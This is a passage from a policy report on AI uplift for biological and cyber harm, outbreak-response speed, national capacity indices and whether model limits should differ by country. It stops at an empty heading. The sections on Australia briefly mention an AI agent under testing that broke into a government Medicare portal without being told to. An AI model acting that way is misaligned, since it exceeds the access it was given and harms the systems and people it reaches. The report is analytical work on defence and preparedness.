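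### How much AI helps a novice

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. The researchers assigned 77 of them to use leading language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance in a real laboratory on practical tasks that stood in for some of the skills a biological attacker would need. The models ran without the filters that usually block dangerous requests.

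Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the group without AI. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. But the researchers had planned for many more successes, 40.4 per cent with AI and 18.8 per cent without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The result therefore does not rule out that AI helped substantially.

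Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may instead have made success less likely. At 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group than in the other group completed the stage. The pooled estimate deserves less weight than the planned comparison, because the researchers designed the pooled analysis after the trial had ended.

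Leading models beat experts on written biology tests, yet the effect was small. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show people what to do with their hands.

The trial could overstate the danger, because participants received an equipped laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and did not have to combine the tasks into a single project. It could also understate the danger, because participants had only four hours of training in using AI and the models date from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

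Models have improved a great deal since then. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This is the company's own assessment, and it concerns groups with money and skills, whom the trial did not study. OpenAI's High threshold in biology does concern novices, so repeating the trial with current models would give direct evidence about whether they meet it, but nobody seems to have published such a repeat.

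### What a delay costs

A hypothetical outbreak shows how much the speed of the response matters. Suppose that 100 people are infected and the number of cases doubles every 5 days until the outbreak is stopped. A country that stops it on day 15 has 800 cases, while one that takes until day 45 has about 51,000. The 30-day delay allows six more doublings, so the outbreak becomes 64 times as large.

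The cost of the delay depends heavily on how fast the disease spreads:

| Cases double every | Cases on day 15 | Cases on day 45 | Effect of the 30-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 800 | about 51,000 | 64 times as many |
| 10 days | about 280 | about 2,300 | 8 times as many |
| 20 days | about 170 | about 480 | 2.8 times as many |

The example allows a rough comparison between help for attackers and help for responders, although real outbreaks do not stop on a single day and a fast response cannot save everyone who is already infected. If cases double every 5 days and AI makes successful attacks 1.4 times as common, responding 2.5 days sooner would cancel the increase in expected cases. If AI makes them 2.62 times as common, the top of the trial's interval, the response would have to be about 7 days faster. If cases double only every 20 days, the figures are about 10 and 28 days.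 These estimates apply a ratio for laboratory tasks to whole attacks, which is a large simplification.

AI could also affect the kind of outbreak an attacker causes. If it helped a skilled group cause an outbreak that doubled every 5 days instead of every 10, a country would have to respond in half the time to limit it to the same number of cases. Anthropic's warning about well-resourced groups may therefore matter more than the trial's results for novices.

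### The 7-1-7 target

The 15 days in the example are the total that health officials allow themselves under the 7-1-7 target. Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, define its three parts:

- Detect an outbreak within 7 days of its emergence. For a disease that is not normally present, emergence is the day the first linked patient develops symptoms, and detection is the day somebody first records the event in any system.
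- Notify the public-health authorities within 1 day of detection.
- Complete the early response within 7 days of notification. This consists of up to seven actions, such as sending investigators, confirming the cause in a laboratory and informing the public.

Tom Frieden, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and his colleagues proposed the target in 2021. Devpolicy Blog's *Stronger outbreak responses in the Pacific start with locally embedded knowledge* explains that earlier frameworks measured whether a country had a laboratory or surveillance system, not how quickly it had dealt with its last outbreak. The World Health Organization (WHO) has since included the target in its programme of work.

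Most outbreaks miss the 7-1-7 target. *7-1-7 data insights* (2026), by the 7-1-7 Alliance, which promotes the target, compares outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases with other outbreaks. Watakulsin and colleagues studied Thailand.

| Events | Detected in time | Notified in time | Responded in time | Met all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 109 vaccine-preventable outbreaks, 12 countries | 73% | 78% | 39% | 23% |
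| 484 other outbreaks, 20 countries | – | – | 60% | 40% |
| 1,435 events in Thailand, 2024–25 | 85% | 73% | 83% | 50% |

An earlier study of five countries, *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, found median times of 6 days for detection, 0 for notification and 8 for response. Only 27 per cent of events met all three parts of the target, although the medians were close to it.

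Small failures at each stage compound. In Thailand, multiplying the three success rates gives 0.85 × 0.73 × 0.83 = 52 per cent, close to the 50 per cent that met the whole target. For the vaccine-preventable outbreaks the product is 22 per cent, and the actual figure was 23. Delays at one stage therefore seem largely unrelated to delays at the next. A country has to be very good at all three stages, since even a 90 per cent success rate at each would produce only 73 per cent overall.

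An attacker might use an unfamiliar disease, and detection would probably be the weak point. For the most dangerous diseases, Thai officials met the detection target only 71 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for notification and 99 per cent for response. Patients often seek care late, and doctors may not suspect a rare disease. According to the 7-1-7 Alliance's *Epidemics That Didn't Happen*, low suspicion among health workers delayed detection in nearly one in three outbreaks, and late laboratory confirmation delayed the response in 27 per cent.

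WHO now wants every country to be able to detect and understand new threats within 24 hours by 2030, according to allAfrica's *WHO Pandemic Hub Sets Ambitious Goal to Detect New Outbreaks* (2026). That is ambitious, since many countries struggle to do it within a week.

The 7-1-7 figures probably make responses look faster than they are. They cover only outbreaks that were eventually detected, in countries that chose to measure their own performance. The measured time also ends when officials complete their early actions, even if the disease is still spreading, so the true response time may be much longer than 15 days.

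### Ebola in Congo, Uganda and Nigeria

An Ebola epidemic in 2026 shows how much outcomes can differ when the same virus reaches different countries. The virus is a rare type of Ebola with no approved vaccine. *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (Bos, 2026) reports that the first known patient in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a health worker, developed symptoms around 24 or 25 April. WHO learned of an unknown illness on 5 May, and the government declared an outbreak on 15 May. By then officials had recorded 43 deaths, according to AP's *Ebola Outbreak Remains Out of Control in DR Congo* (2026).

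WHO heard of the illness 10 or 11 days after the first known case, while the 7-1-7 target allows 8 days for detection and notification together. But the Red Cross reported that a series of deaths had frightened people in the area since 30 March, and some researchers think the outbreak could have begun in February. If it began on 30 March, the declaration came 46 days later, about as long as the slow country takes in the invented example.

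By 29 November, WHO had counted 12,366 confirmed cases and 6,082 deaths in Congo, according to Infokava's *Ebola in Congo kills more than 6,000* (2026). The epidemic grew more slowly than the invented epidemic. If about half the early patients died, as later ones did, 43 deaths imply about 90 cases in mid-May. The Rio Times' *Congo Ebola Outbreak Passes 11,500 Cases* (2026) gives WHO's count for 23 September as 7,890, which implies cases doubled about every 20 days on average. At that rate, a month's delay nearly triples the number of cases. The mid-May estimate is uncertain because health workers probably missed many infections.

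Uganda confirmed 20 cases of the same disease, and its outbreak ended in July. Nigeria had one case, a woman who had travelled from Uganda, and all 62 of her contacts completed quarantine without a second case in the official counts. Uganda had used 7-1-7 to find weaknesses in its earlier responses. When a separate Ebola outbreak began in Uganda in 2025, officials detected it in 10 days and began responding within one, according to Global Health NOW (2026). This was a success, but detection still took three days longer than the 7-day target.

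The comparison is not a fair test of the three health systems. Uganda and Nigeria knew what to look for once Congo had declared its outbreak, and they had far fewer infected people to find. Eastern Congo is also at war, and people there have attacked health workers, killing some. The head of Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, told Reuters that over 80 per cent of new cases were people not on contact tracers' lists (Khaleej Times, *Africa CDC says Ebola outbreak still out of control*, 2026). But war and mistrust are part of a country's vulnerability, and they would also slow its response to a deliberate outbreak.

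Congo also had more experience of Ebola than almost any other country, and international organisations had praised its expertise, but this did not help much when local health workers failed to suspect the disease. The response has since improved in places. UN agencies and Africa CDC report in a joint statement (allAfrica, *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak*, 2026) that health workers have controlled most of the early centres of the epidemic, and that the number of laboratories able to test for the virus has risen from two to more than two dozen.

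### What the Global Health Security Index measures

The best-known attempt to score whole countries is the Global Health Security Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and Johns Hopkins University developed with the research company Economist Impact. It covers 195 countries using public information, and its latest global edition is from 2021. GHS Index's *Global preparedness* (2021) gives an average score of 38.9 out of 100, almost the same as in 2019. Countries averaged 32.3 for detection and reporting, and 10.3 for their ability to deploy medical staff and countermeasures such as vaccines, treatments and tests.

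NTI and several partners published a version for Africa in 2026. According to NTI's *Risky Business* (2026), the continent's average score rose from 32.4 in 2021 to 41.5, and 52 of its 54 countries improved by at least a point. Most countries now monitor wastewater or the environment for disease, and 48 can sequence genomes. But governments' financial commitments to pandemic preparedness have declined, and fewer countries can distribute vaccines and treatments in an emergency than can develop them.

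A high score on the index does not guarantee a good response. The United States scored highly in 2019, and Devex notes that COVID-19 led people to question the value of such assessments. The index can show that a country has an emergency centre, but not whether its staff will answer calls or have the authority to spend money. The 7-1-7 records are better evidence of that, though they provide little evidence of how a country would handle an event much larger than those it has already faced. A developer that wanted to take outside defences into account would need both the index and the 7-1-7 records.

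### Vaccines, the pandemic agreement and funding

The 100 Days Mission, an international goal that the G7 countries backed in 2021, is to have vaccines, treatments and tests ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. In the invented outbreak, where cases double every 5 days, they would double 20 times in 100 days, to more than 100 million. A vaccine that arrived then would still save lives, but it could not be the first defence. If isolation and contact tracing stretched the doubling time to 20 days, there would be only 3,200 cases by day 100, few enough for vaccination to have a chance of ending the outbreak.

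Congo has had to wait longer for a vaccine because the licensed Ebola vaccine targets a different type of the virus and does not reliably protect against this one. Health workers reportedly began giving an experimental vaccine to patients' contacts on 30 November, 199 days after the declaration.

For diseases that already have a vaccine, delays in vaccination are mostly organisational. The 7-1-7 Alliance cites modelling by Australia's Burnet Institute, which suggests that starting vaccination on day 15 instead of at the usual time would prevent about 80 per cent of cases in cholera outbreaks, and up to 55 per cent in measles outbreaks where few people are already vaccinated. The alliance recommends keeping emergency money at district level so that local teams don't have to wait for approval from the capital.

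Countries adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty, in May 2025, but they cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, along with the vaccines and treatments that companies develop from them. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that richer countries want to let users obtain genetic data anonymously, which would leave poorer countries sharing it with no guarantee of receiving the resulting vaccines. In November 2026, governments said they still hoped to finish the annex by May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)), after which countries would still need time to ratify the treaty.

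Some systems that detect outbreaks have lost funding. Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, raised $9 billion of the $11.9 billion it sought in 2025, largely because the United States refused to contribute. Gavi says the shortfall has affected its ability to monitor outbreaks, according to Health Policy Watch's *Global Reduction in Unvaccinated Children* (2026). UNICEF's head of immunisation said funding shortages had also affected outbreak surveillance more widely, and Oman Observer's *UN warns of cracks in global immunisation system* (2026) reports that countries submitted only 18 national immunisation surveys for 2025, down from 50 a year earlier. African countries have gained laboratories and emergency centres while funding for routine monitoring is falling. Preparedness scores may not reflect these cuts for years, because buildings and equipment remain after staff leave.

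### Telling an attack from a natural outbreak

A deliberate outbreak may at first look exactly like a natural one. Health workers have to isolate patients, trace their contacts and identify the disease whatever its origin, so they can contain an outbreak before anyone knows whether it was deliberate. As with a cyberattack, identifying who was responsible matters mainly for preventing the next attack, and the 7-1-7 target has no stage for it.

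Investigators might suspect an attack if a disease appeared at the same time among unconnected groups of people, or in a place with no plausible natural source. Neither would be proof, since infected travellers can produce both patterns. A criminal investigation would have to establish much more than when an outbreak began, and even that can be difficult. In the Congo epidemic, researchers were still debating four months after the declaration whether the outbreak had begun in April, in March or earlier.

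Failing to recognize an attack leaves the attacker free, while wrongly suspecting one could lead a government to accuse another country. A visible police investigation might also discourage sick people from coming forward, which would slow detection, already a difficult stage. Health officials and police need to agree in advance who leads an investigation and what information they can share. In the 2021 Global Health Security Index, countries averaged only 22.1 out of 100 for links between their public-health and security authorities.

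AI developers might hold useful evidence, as Anthropic did in the espionage case, unless the attacker ran an open-weight model privately. But a developer would need to know roughly what to look for, and the attacker's conversations with the model might have taken place months before anybody fell ill.

### Why one country's capacity is not enough

A slow response in one country can harm another, even one with an excellent health system. NTI's *Global Health Security Index* argues this about natural, accidental and intentional threats. People infected in Congo's epidemic reached Kenya, where nine people fell ill, and doctors in the Netherlands, Britain and Germany treated patients who had caught the virus there.

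Suppose a country stops 95 per cent of imported cases before they spread. If 10 infected people arrive, the chance that it stops all of them is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. If 100 arrive because its neighbours have let the outbreak grow, the chance falls to about 0.6 per cent, even though its own health system is no worse. Nigeria had to follow 62 people because of one patient, so at the same rate 100 patients would also mean following 6,200 people for three weeks each.

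National capacity still matters a great deal, as the contrast between 20 cases in Uganda and more than 12,000 in Congo suggests. A country that stops 95 per cent of imported cases will have far fewer outbreaks to fight than one that stops half. But it remains exposed to outbreaks that other countries fail to contain, whereas a fraud against a bank in one country does not spread by itself to banks in others.

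This makes it hard to set a separate safe limit for each country when the harm is biological. If a developer withheld a model from countries with weak health systems and released it in a country with a strong one, someone could use it there to cause an outbreak that spread to the weak ones. The limit would have to reflect the slowest responders an outbreak might reach, wherever the model was released. Richer countries would then have a direct interest in helping those responders. Donors have pledged about $2.9 billion for the epidemic in Congo, but in mid-November the head of Africa CDC was still asking them to release some $1.6 billion of it.

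## Should the limit differ by country? Measuring and comparing national capacity

Health officials record how long they take to respond to outbreaks, but nobody seems to keep comparable records for cyberattacks or other AI-enabled harms. A developer or regulator that wanted to set a separate limit for each country would need another way to compare countries' capacity to respond. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes using indicators, which are measurable facts that stand in for something harder to observe. An assessor groups them under vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity.

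### What the framework measures

Gandhi and colleagues suggest indicators for two kinds of risk, which they chose because developers' safety frameworks already cover them.

| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Share of people who use the internet and bank online; number and severity of past attacks | Hospital beds per person; infant mortality; mass gatherings; terrorist groups; availability of materials and expertise |
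| Coping capacity | Incident response teams; number of security professionals; how widely organisations install patches | Emergency plans; trained responders; stockpiles of medical countermeasures |
| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists; security rules for critical infrastructure; public knowledge of online safety | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA; sharing of warnings; public preparedness |

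The vulnerability measures for both risks include national income, tax revenue as a share of the economy, and the government's control of its territory. An assessor could get the data from published statistics, outside experts or questionnaires filled in by officials, and present the result as a number or a label such as "high readiness".

The categories overlap. Hospital beds come under vulnerability, but a country also uses them to respond, so adding the categories together could make a country with weak hospitals lose points twice. Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would occur if society made no meaningful response. That definition would have separated the damage per day from the number of days to containment in the invented example of countries A and B. They rejected it as too hard to apply, presumably because every real country responds somehow.

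### The trial on Australia

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, whose AI policy they knew well, using public data.

| | Reassuring | Less reassuring |
|---|---|---|
| Health system | 5th in the world for healthcare capacity in the 2021 Global Health Security Index | 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an OECD average of 4.6 |
| Chemical and biological attacks | Full marks for real-time disease surveillance; a national response plan | No duty to screen orders for synthetic DNA; only two of six Queensland hospitals in a survey had held relevant training in the past year |
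| Cyberattacks | Top tier of an index by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency; a national response centre that works around the clock | 15 per cent of government entities met the required security practices in 2024; 30.5 per cent of businesses with at least ten staff reported attacks, against an OECD average of 19.5 per cent |

Some of these figures are hard to interpret. Australian businesses may suffer more attacks than those elsewhere, or they may be better at noticing them, which would be good news. Another entry, a grade of B− for Australia's chemical and biological response plan measured against a NATO standard, appears to come from Anthropic's model Claude.

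Gandhi and colleagues did not calculate an overall score. They concluded that Australia could improve its medical stockpiles, its screening and training for chemical and biological attacks, its government's cybersecurity and its cyber workforce. They could not tell whether Australia was resilient enough, because they had not defined an ideal level of resilience or collected the same data for other countries. They also found no cybersecurity index with usable detail behind its scores.

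The missing baseline makes it hard to set a limit. A ranking shows that one country is better prepared than another, but a safe limit depends on how much harm a country would suffer. Australia could be fifth in the world and still respond too slowly. Turning an indicator into a limit would require knowing how many days of response time, or how many dollars of damage, each improvement in the indicator saves. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that this causal evidence is missing and describe their results as a preliminary input.

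### Would it have revealed the weaknesses of 2026?

The trial did point towards weaknesses in the Australian government, where the failure occurred. If only 15 per cent of government entities met the required practices, an intrusion like the one at the Medicare statistics portal should not have been very surprising. Gandhi and colleagues, who published less than a year before the intrusion, also found no documented use of AI incident databases by the Australian government, and suggested that it might lack a systematic view of AI failures.

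Australia had a top-tier ranking and a 24-hour response centre, but OpenAI's warning went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. An assessor who asked only whether the centre existed would have missed this weakness.

The framework has no indicator of response time, which would have been the most useful one. An assessor could borrow the method of the 7-1-7 target and record how long each agency took to notice and contain its last ten intrusions. Agencies could also test themselves cheaply by having someone send a realistic warning at 2 a.m. and timing how long it takes to reach a person with the authority to switch off a server.

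The framework's scope would still have had two gaps. Gandhi and colleagues considered including loss of control over AI but left it out because they thought the definitions were not ready, so they assessed Australia's readiness for criminals but not for an agent that nobody had told to break in. The second gap is that OpenAI accounted for much of the delay, and no score for Australia could have reflected how often an American company searched the records of its own tests.

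Turning the indicators into one number could also hide a weak stage. Suppose one country has a 90 per cent chance of detecting an attack in time, the same chance of tracing it in time, and a 10 per cent chance of stopping it in time. A second country has a 63 per cent chance at each stage. Both average 63 per cent, but if the stages are independent, the first country succeeds at all three only 8 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1), and the second succeeds 25 per cent of the time. A regulator who relied on the averages would set the same limit for both.

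### Scoring companies as well as countries

In August 2026 a different team applied the same three categories to companies. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, ask how a company that supplies AI agents makes it easier or harder for everyone else to cope when an agent fails. They use 16 indicators, including:

- vulnerability: how widely customers use the agents, and how much the agents may do without a person's approval
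- coping capacity: whether someone can halt an agent quickly, whether its actions are on record, and whether the company repairs the damage
- adaptive capacity: whether the company reports incidents publicly, commits to limits in advance and lets outsiders test its agents

Simons and colleagues tested the indicators on Microsoft. They searched 21 of its public documents for 306 keywords, read the matches and kept 142 passages. Microsoft did best where safety and its product strategy coincided, such as giving each agent a verifiable identity and selling security tools. It did worse on fixed red lines, duties to shut agents down in an emergency, compensation for people an agent harmed, and disclosure of incidents, where a promise might cost it money. Many of the riskiest uses led to an internal notification rather than a ban.

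Risk thresholds produced 25 matching passages, more than any other of the most frequent subjects, and repairing errors produced 15, but Microsoft's firm commitments on both were weak. Simons and colleagues could not have found this by counting mentions. They had to read the passages and ask whether Microsoft was making a promise or expressing a hope.

They warn that a practice missing from public documents may still exist inside the company, and that they could not check whether Microsoft follows the practices it describes. A study of one company cannot show what the industry does, and nobody has yet tested whether companies with better results have fewer or milder incidents. But the method examines the part of the response that took most of the time in the Medicare case. An assessor who asked how OpenAI logged, searched and disclosed its agents' behaviour would have learned more about Australia's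 likely response time than one who counted Australian programmers. The indicators concern agents that a company supplies to others, so they would first need a small extension to cover agents still being tested, as OpenAI's was.

### How unequal countries are

Existing cross-country figures mostly measure how ready countries are to use AI. *AI Preparedness Index Shows Global South Is Not Ready* (Vota, 2026) reports average scores from the International Monetary Fund of 0.68 for advanced economies, 0.46 for emerging markets and 0.32 for low-income countries, where higher is better. For national AI policy, 48 per cent of countries scored zero. In those countries, a developer that discovered an incident might not know which office to call.

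The IMF's index is a poor guide to safe limits because it counts digital infrastructure as an advantage. Gandhi and colleagues count internet use as a vulnerability, since a society that relies on digital services is harmed more when they fail. If a country connects all its hospitals to the internet, its score improves on the IMF's index and worsens on Gandhi and colleagues' measure.

Poorer countries are less exposed to cyberattacks because fewer of their people are online. In low-income countries, 23 per cent of people use the internet, compared with 94 per cent in high-income ones (Down To Earth, *World Bank launches first digital strategy to expand internet access*, 2026). But exposure may be growing faster than protection. Johnson Asiama, the governor of Ghana's central bank, said in October that Africa had made great progress with digital payments and identification, but that gaps in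 regulation and cybersecurity persisted (MyJoyOnline, *Africa risks falling further behind without urgent action on AI*, 2026). A country where most people pay by phone and few people investigate fraud could be in more danger than its low internet use suggests.

There are reasonable data on responses to disease outbreaks, but less evidence on cyber defence. The ITU's index put Australia in its top tier in the same year that most Australian government bodies fell short of the required practices, so a high tier does not guarantee good practice. The World Economic Forum's survey records only perceptions, and neither source gives a response time. Anyone who set national limits today would have little more than rankings and opinions to go on for cyberattacks.

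### Which countries got Mythos Preview early

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview is an example of a company dividing access to a powerful defensive tool between countries. The first 50 or so partners were mostly American companies, and the June expansion was the first big step beyond the United States and Britain, according to NDTV's *India Among 15 Countries Granted Access To Anthropic's Powerful 'Mythos' AI* (2026). The expansion brought the total to about 200 organisations, but Anthropic declined to name the new ones (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026)).

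Mint's *India gets access to Claude Mythos*, citing the Financial Times, names 14 of the added countries: India, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and eight in western Europe. None is in Africa or Latin America, though the list is incomplete. Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which is sensible for a tool that could help attackers but would tend to exclude the weakest defenders.

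People outside the countries where the partners are headquartered also benefit. Anthropic chose partners whose failure could affect many people, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million. It says most of the new organisations also provide critical infrastructure to other countries. When one of them fixes widely used software, a clinic in Kenya can install the same patch as a bank in Paris.

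Having members in a country does not protect everyone there. The Financial Times named Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom among the South Korean companies that got access in June. That autumn, an intruder using ordinary AI tools stole data from 16 South Korean financial firms. Ee and Kraprayoon think a new tool requires money and skilled staff, and a technology company's access does not provide a bank with either.

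Access could also end suddenly. Later in June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop distributing certain advanced models to foreign users without a licence. Some partners kept Mythos Preview, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, learned it could no longer take up its invitation, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. It is unclear whether ENISA has since got access. Canada's government had obtained the model through its national cyber centre, but BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos model* points out that this left Canada relying on the will of an American company. American officials were better placed, and by the end of November, vetted US public-sector security teams could use a successor, Mythos 5.2, through a government cloud service, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders*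 (2026).

Differences between countries in 2026 therefore followed alliances, American export rules and a company's view of which software matters most. Nobody appears to have asked how quickly each country could contain an attack. A formal score of national capacity would be weighed against these considerations, and export rules at least would override it.

### How quickly capacity can fall

The United States has more security companies and AI developers than any other country, but its government has lost expertise quickly. By February 2026 the cybersecurity agency CISA had lost about a third of its staff and closed whole divisions, according to CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same*. Two centres that shared warnings with state and local governments lost funding, and the division that worked with foreign governments effectively closed. The losses included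 members of the agency's red teams, who simulate attacks to find weaknesses, according to *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026).

Supporters of the cuts say they removed inefficiency, but critics include Republicans. Representative Don Bacon, who chairs a House subcommittee on cyber issues, said the administration had "weakened CISA in the last year" (MeriTalk, *Bacon, Walkinshaw Push Congress to Strengthen CISA Amid Rising AI Cyber Threats*). In September the agency was trying to hire hundreds of people while its own budget plan called for further cuts (Starks 2026, *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*). Three Democrats introduced a bill that would make CISA check whether it still had the people and skills it needed, including for AI risks and incident response. An outside assessor would struggle to measure the agency's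 capacity if Congress needs a law to do so.

The office that tests AI models is in a similar position. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, part of the Commerce Department, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The government hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some people think this arrangement could bring the centre more money and influence, while others fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry.

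No public figures show how much slower CISA's responses have become, if they have. In October the agency still confirmed within days that attackers were exploiting the PHP flaws. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) notes that CISA was absent from the government's latest AI security project, so other agencies may have taken over some of its work.

Losing a third of a team can slow its response by much more than a third, because new incidents wait behind unfinished ones. Suppose a team can close 10 incidents a week and receives 6. If incidents arrive at random and the time each one takes varies, a standard formula gives the average time from arrival to closure as 1 ÷ (10 − 6) = 0.25 weeks, or 1.75 days. After losing a third of its staff, the team can close only 6.67 a week, and the average becomes 1 ÷ (6.67 − 6) = 1.5 weeks, or 10.5 days, which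 is six times as long. In the example with constant daily damage, that has the same effect on losses as about 2.6 steps of model capability. If AI tools then raise the number of incidents to 7 a week, the smaller team's backlog keeps growing, while the original team would still close each incident in 2.3 days on average.

Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that an assessment describes a country at one moment, and they suggest tracking indicators over time. A 2024 score for the United States would not reflect any of these losses. A developer that learned of them could tighten the safeguards on a hosted model within days. It could not do this for an open-weight model it had already released, so before release it would have to consider the lowest capacity each country might have in the years that follow.

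### The case for adjusting safeguards by country

Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers could adjust the strength and priority of their safeguards to each jurisdiction's vulnerability and preparedness. If a country is resilient to cyberattacks, a developer might give lower priority to safeguards on a model with some hacking ability. In a less resilient country, the developer might run more tests or set the model to refuse more requests. The proposal does not include withholding whole models from poorer countries.

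A practical argument for varying the limit by country is that identical safeguards would be stricter than necessary in some places and too weak in others. A company also has a limited number of investigators, who would prevent more harm by watching for attacks on countries that would take 40 days to notice them than on countries that would take 4 days.

The strongest objection to country-specific limits is that people often use a model in one country to cause harm in another. Suppose 30 per cent of the attacks on the invented country B come from people inside it, and stricter safeguards there stop them all. B's losses would fall from $2 billion a year to $1.4 billion, still almost three times what it tolerates. The other 70 per cent of attacks would come from people using the model under other countries' looser rules. Some attackers inside B would probably also get access under looser rules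 through a reseller, as the intruder in the South Korean case may have done.

Stricter refusals would also make work harder for B's defenders. Filters on hosted models had already hindered Hugging Face's investigators. If developers made refusals stricter wherever security was weak, the tools would be least useful to the hospitals and police forces that most need help.

Developers can avoid much of this problem by basing limits on the target's country instead of the user's. They can sometimes see that an agent is probing a Ghanaian bank or an Australian government address, and could then stop it sooner or have a person review it first. They could also find out in advance whom to call in each country. None of this would restrict people in Ghana or Australia. This approach would fail when the attacker hides the target or runs the model privately.

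Adjusting the limit to the user's country makes more sense for harms that mostly stay within that country, such as fake recordings of local election candidates or fraud through a payment app used only there. Relatives abroad and foreign governments can still interfere, but a developer could reasonably apply stricter rules before an election in a country whose authorities are slow to correct false reports.

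### Four rules for setting a limit

A regulator could set the limit in at least four ways: by each country's own capacity, by the capacity of the weakest country the harm could reach, by the world average capacity, or at one fixed level with aid for weaker countries.

| Rule | Harm that crosses borders | Open-weight models | Benefits that poorer countries forgo | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each country's own capacity | Attackers can work from a country with a looser limit | Anyone can download the model from anywhere | High, and concentrated in the weakest countries | Every country, repeatedly |
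| Weakest affected country | Protects every country, if all developers comply | Developers would often have to withhold the model | High, though richer countries lose them too | One country's score decides for everybody |
| World average | Leaves weaker countries exposed | Easy to apply but too loose for weaker countries | Moderate | Every country, plus a choice of weights |
| One fixed limit with aid | Depends on the level and on when the aid arrives | Lasts until another developer publishes | Lower if the aid works | Scores guide the aid and need not change the limit |

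One option is to set the limit for every country by what the weakest can handle. This rule suits biological attacks, because outbreaks spread between countries. In the invented example, it would keep the model two steps below its present capability. Country A could have accepted a model 1.3 steps above the present one, so it would give up 3.3 steps.

With nearly 200 countries instead of two, at least one would always be at war, and its health system or cyber defences would set the limit for everyone. The rule becomes more reasonable if the regulator counts only the countries a capability would affect. Fraud that depends on the South Korean banking system can be judged by South Korea's defences, but a contagious disease has to be judged by almost every country's.

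Basing the limit on a world average is easier to defend politically but works worse in practice. Countries A and B take 4 and 40 days to contain an attack, an average of 22 days. A country with that response time would lose 10 × 22 × $5 million = $1.1 billion a year, and the capability would have to come down by about 1.1 steps to bring the loss to $500 million. That limit would be too strict for A, which would lose only $91 million a year, and too loose for B, which would lose $909 million. If A then cut its response from 4 days to 1, the average would fall, the regulator would loosen the limit, and B's losses would rise to about $976 million.

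A single limit for all countries also depends on an assumption about how quickly they respond. At the present level of capability in the example, a country stays within $500 million a year only if it contains each attack within 10 days. A regulator that set the limit at that level would be implicitly assuming that every country can do this. Aid would then have to make the assumption true in B.

Aid may not be enough to build this capacity in time. The World Bank's new digital strategy, launched on 20 October, includes shared AI computing for Africa and Latin America, and lists cybersecurity and fraud prevention as necessary safeguards. Asiama asked the IMF to expand its help with cybersecurity, risk management and supervision. Both are at least as much about adopting AI as about defending against it. Ee and Kraprayoon warn that it could take years to train enough skilled people, while the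 adaptation buffer may last only 4 to 14 months. Donors also do not always pay what they pledge, as in the Congo epidemic.

Aid would arrive sooner if it went through companies that already protect many organisations. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest giving better tools to cloud providers and to firms that run security for others. One firm might monitor the networks of 50 clinics that can't afford their own overnight security staff. They also want defenders in allied countries to get practical help. Many of the countries with the least capacity are not close American allies, so someone else would have to fund help for them.

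### What poorer countries would give up

A limit that protects a country from AI may also deny it improvements to schools, clinics and jobs. The World Bank is promoting "small AI", which includes tools that identify crop diseases, help health workers or manage a shop's stock. These tools do not need a model that can hack a bank. Poorer countries lose much less if developers filter hacking requests than if they withhold the whole model. The people who defend those countries' networks would lose more from the filtering.

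Where a model cannot be divided in this way, the safe limit depends on how much harm people tolerate as well as on capacity. A country with few doctors might reasonably accept more fraud in exchange for an AI system that helps nurses diagnose malaria. A developer in California cannot use numbers of hospital beds and patch rates to work out whether people there would accept this. Gandhi and colleagues recognise that attitudes to risk differ between communities, and want the people affected to help decide which risks the framework covers.

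### Who would do the scoring

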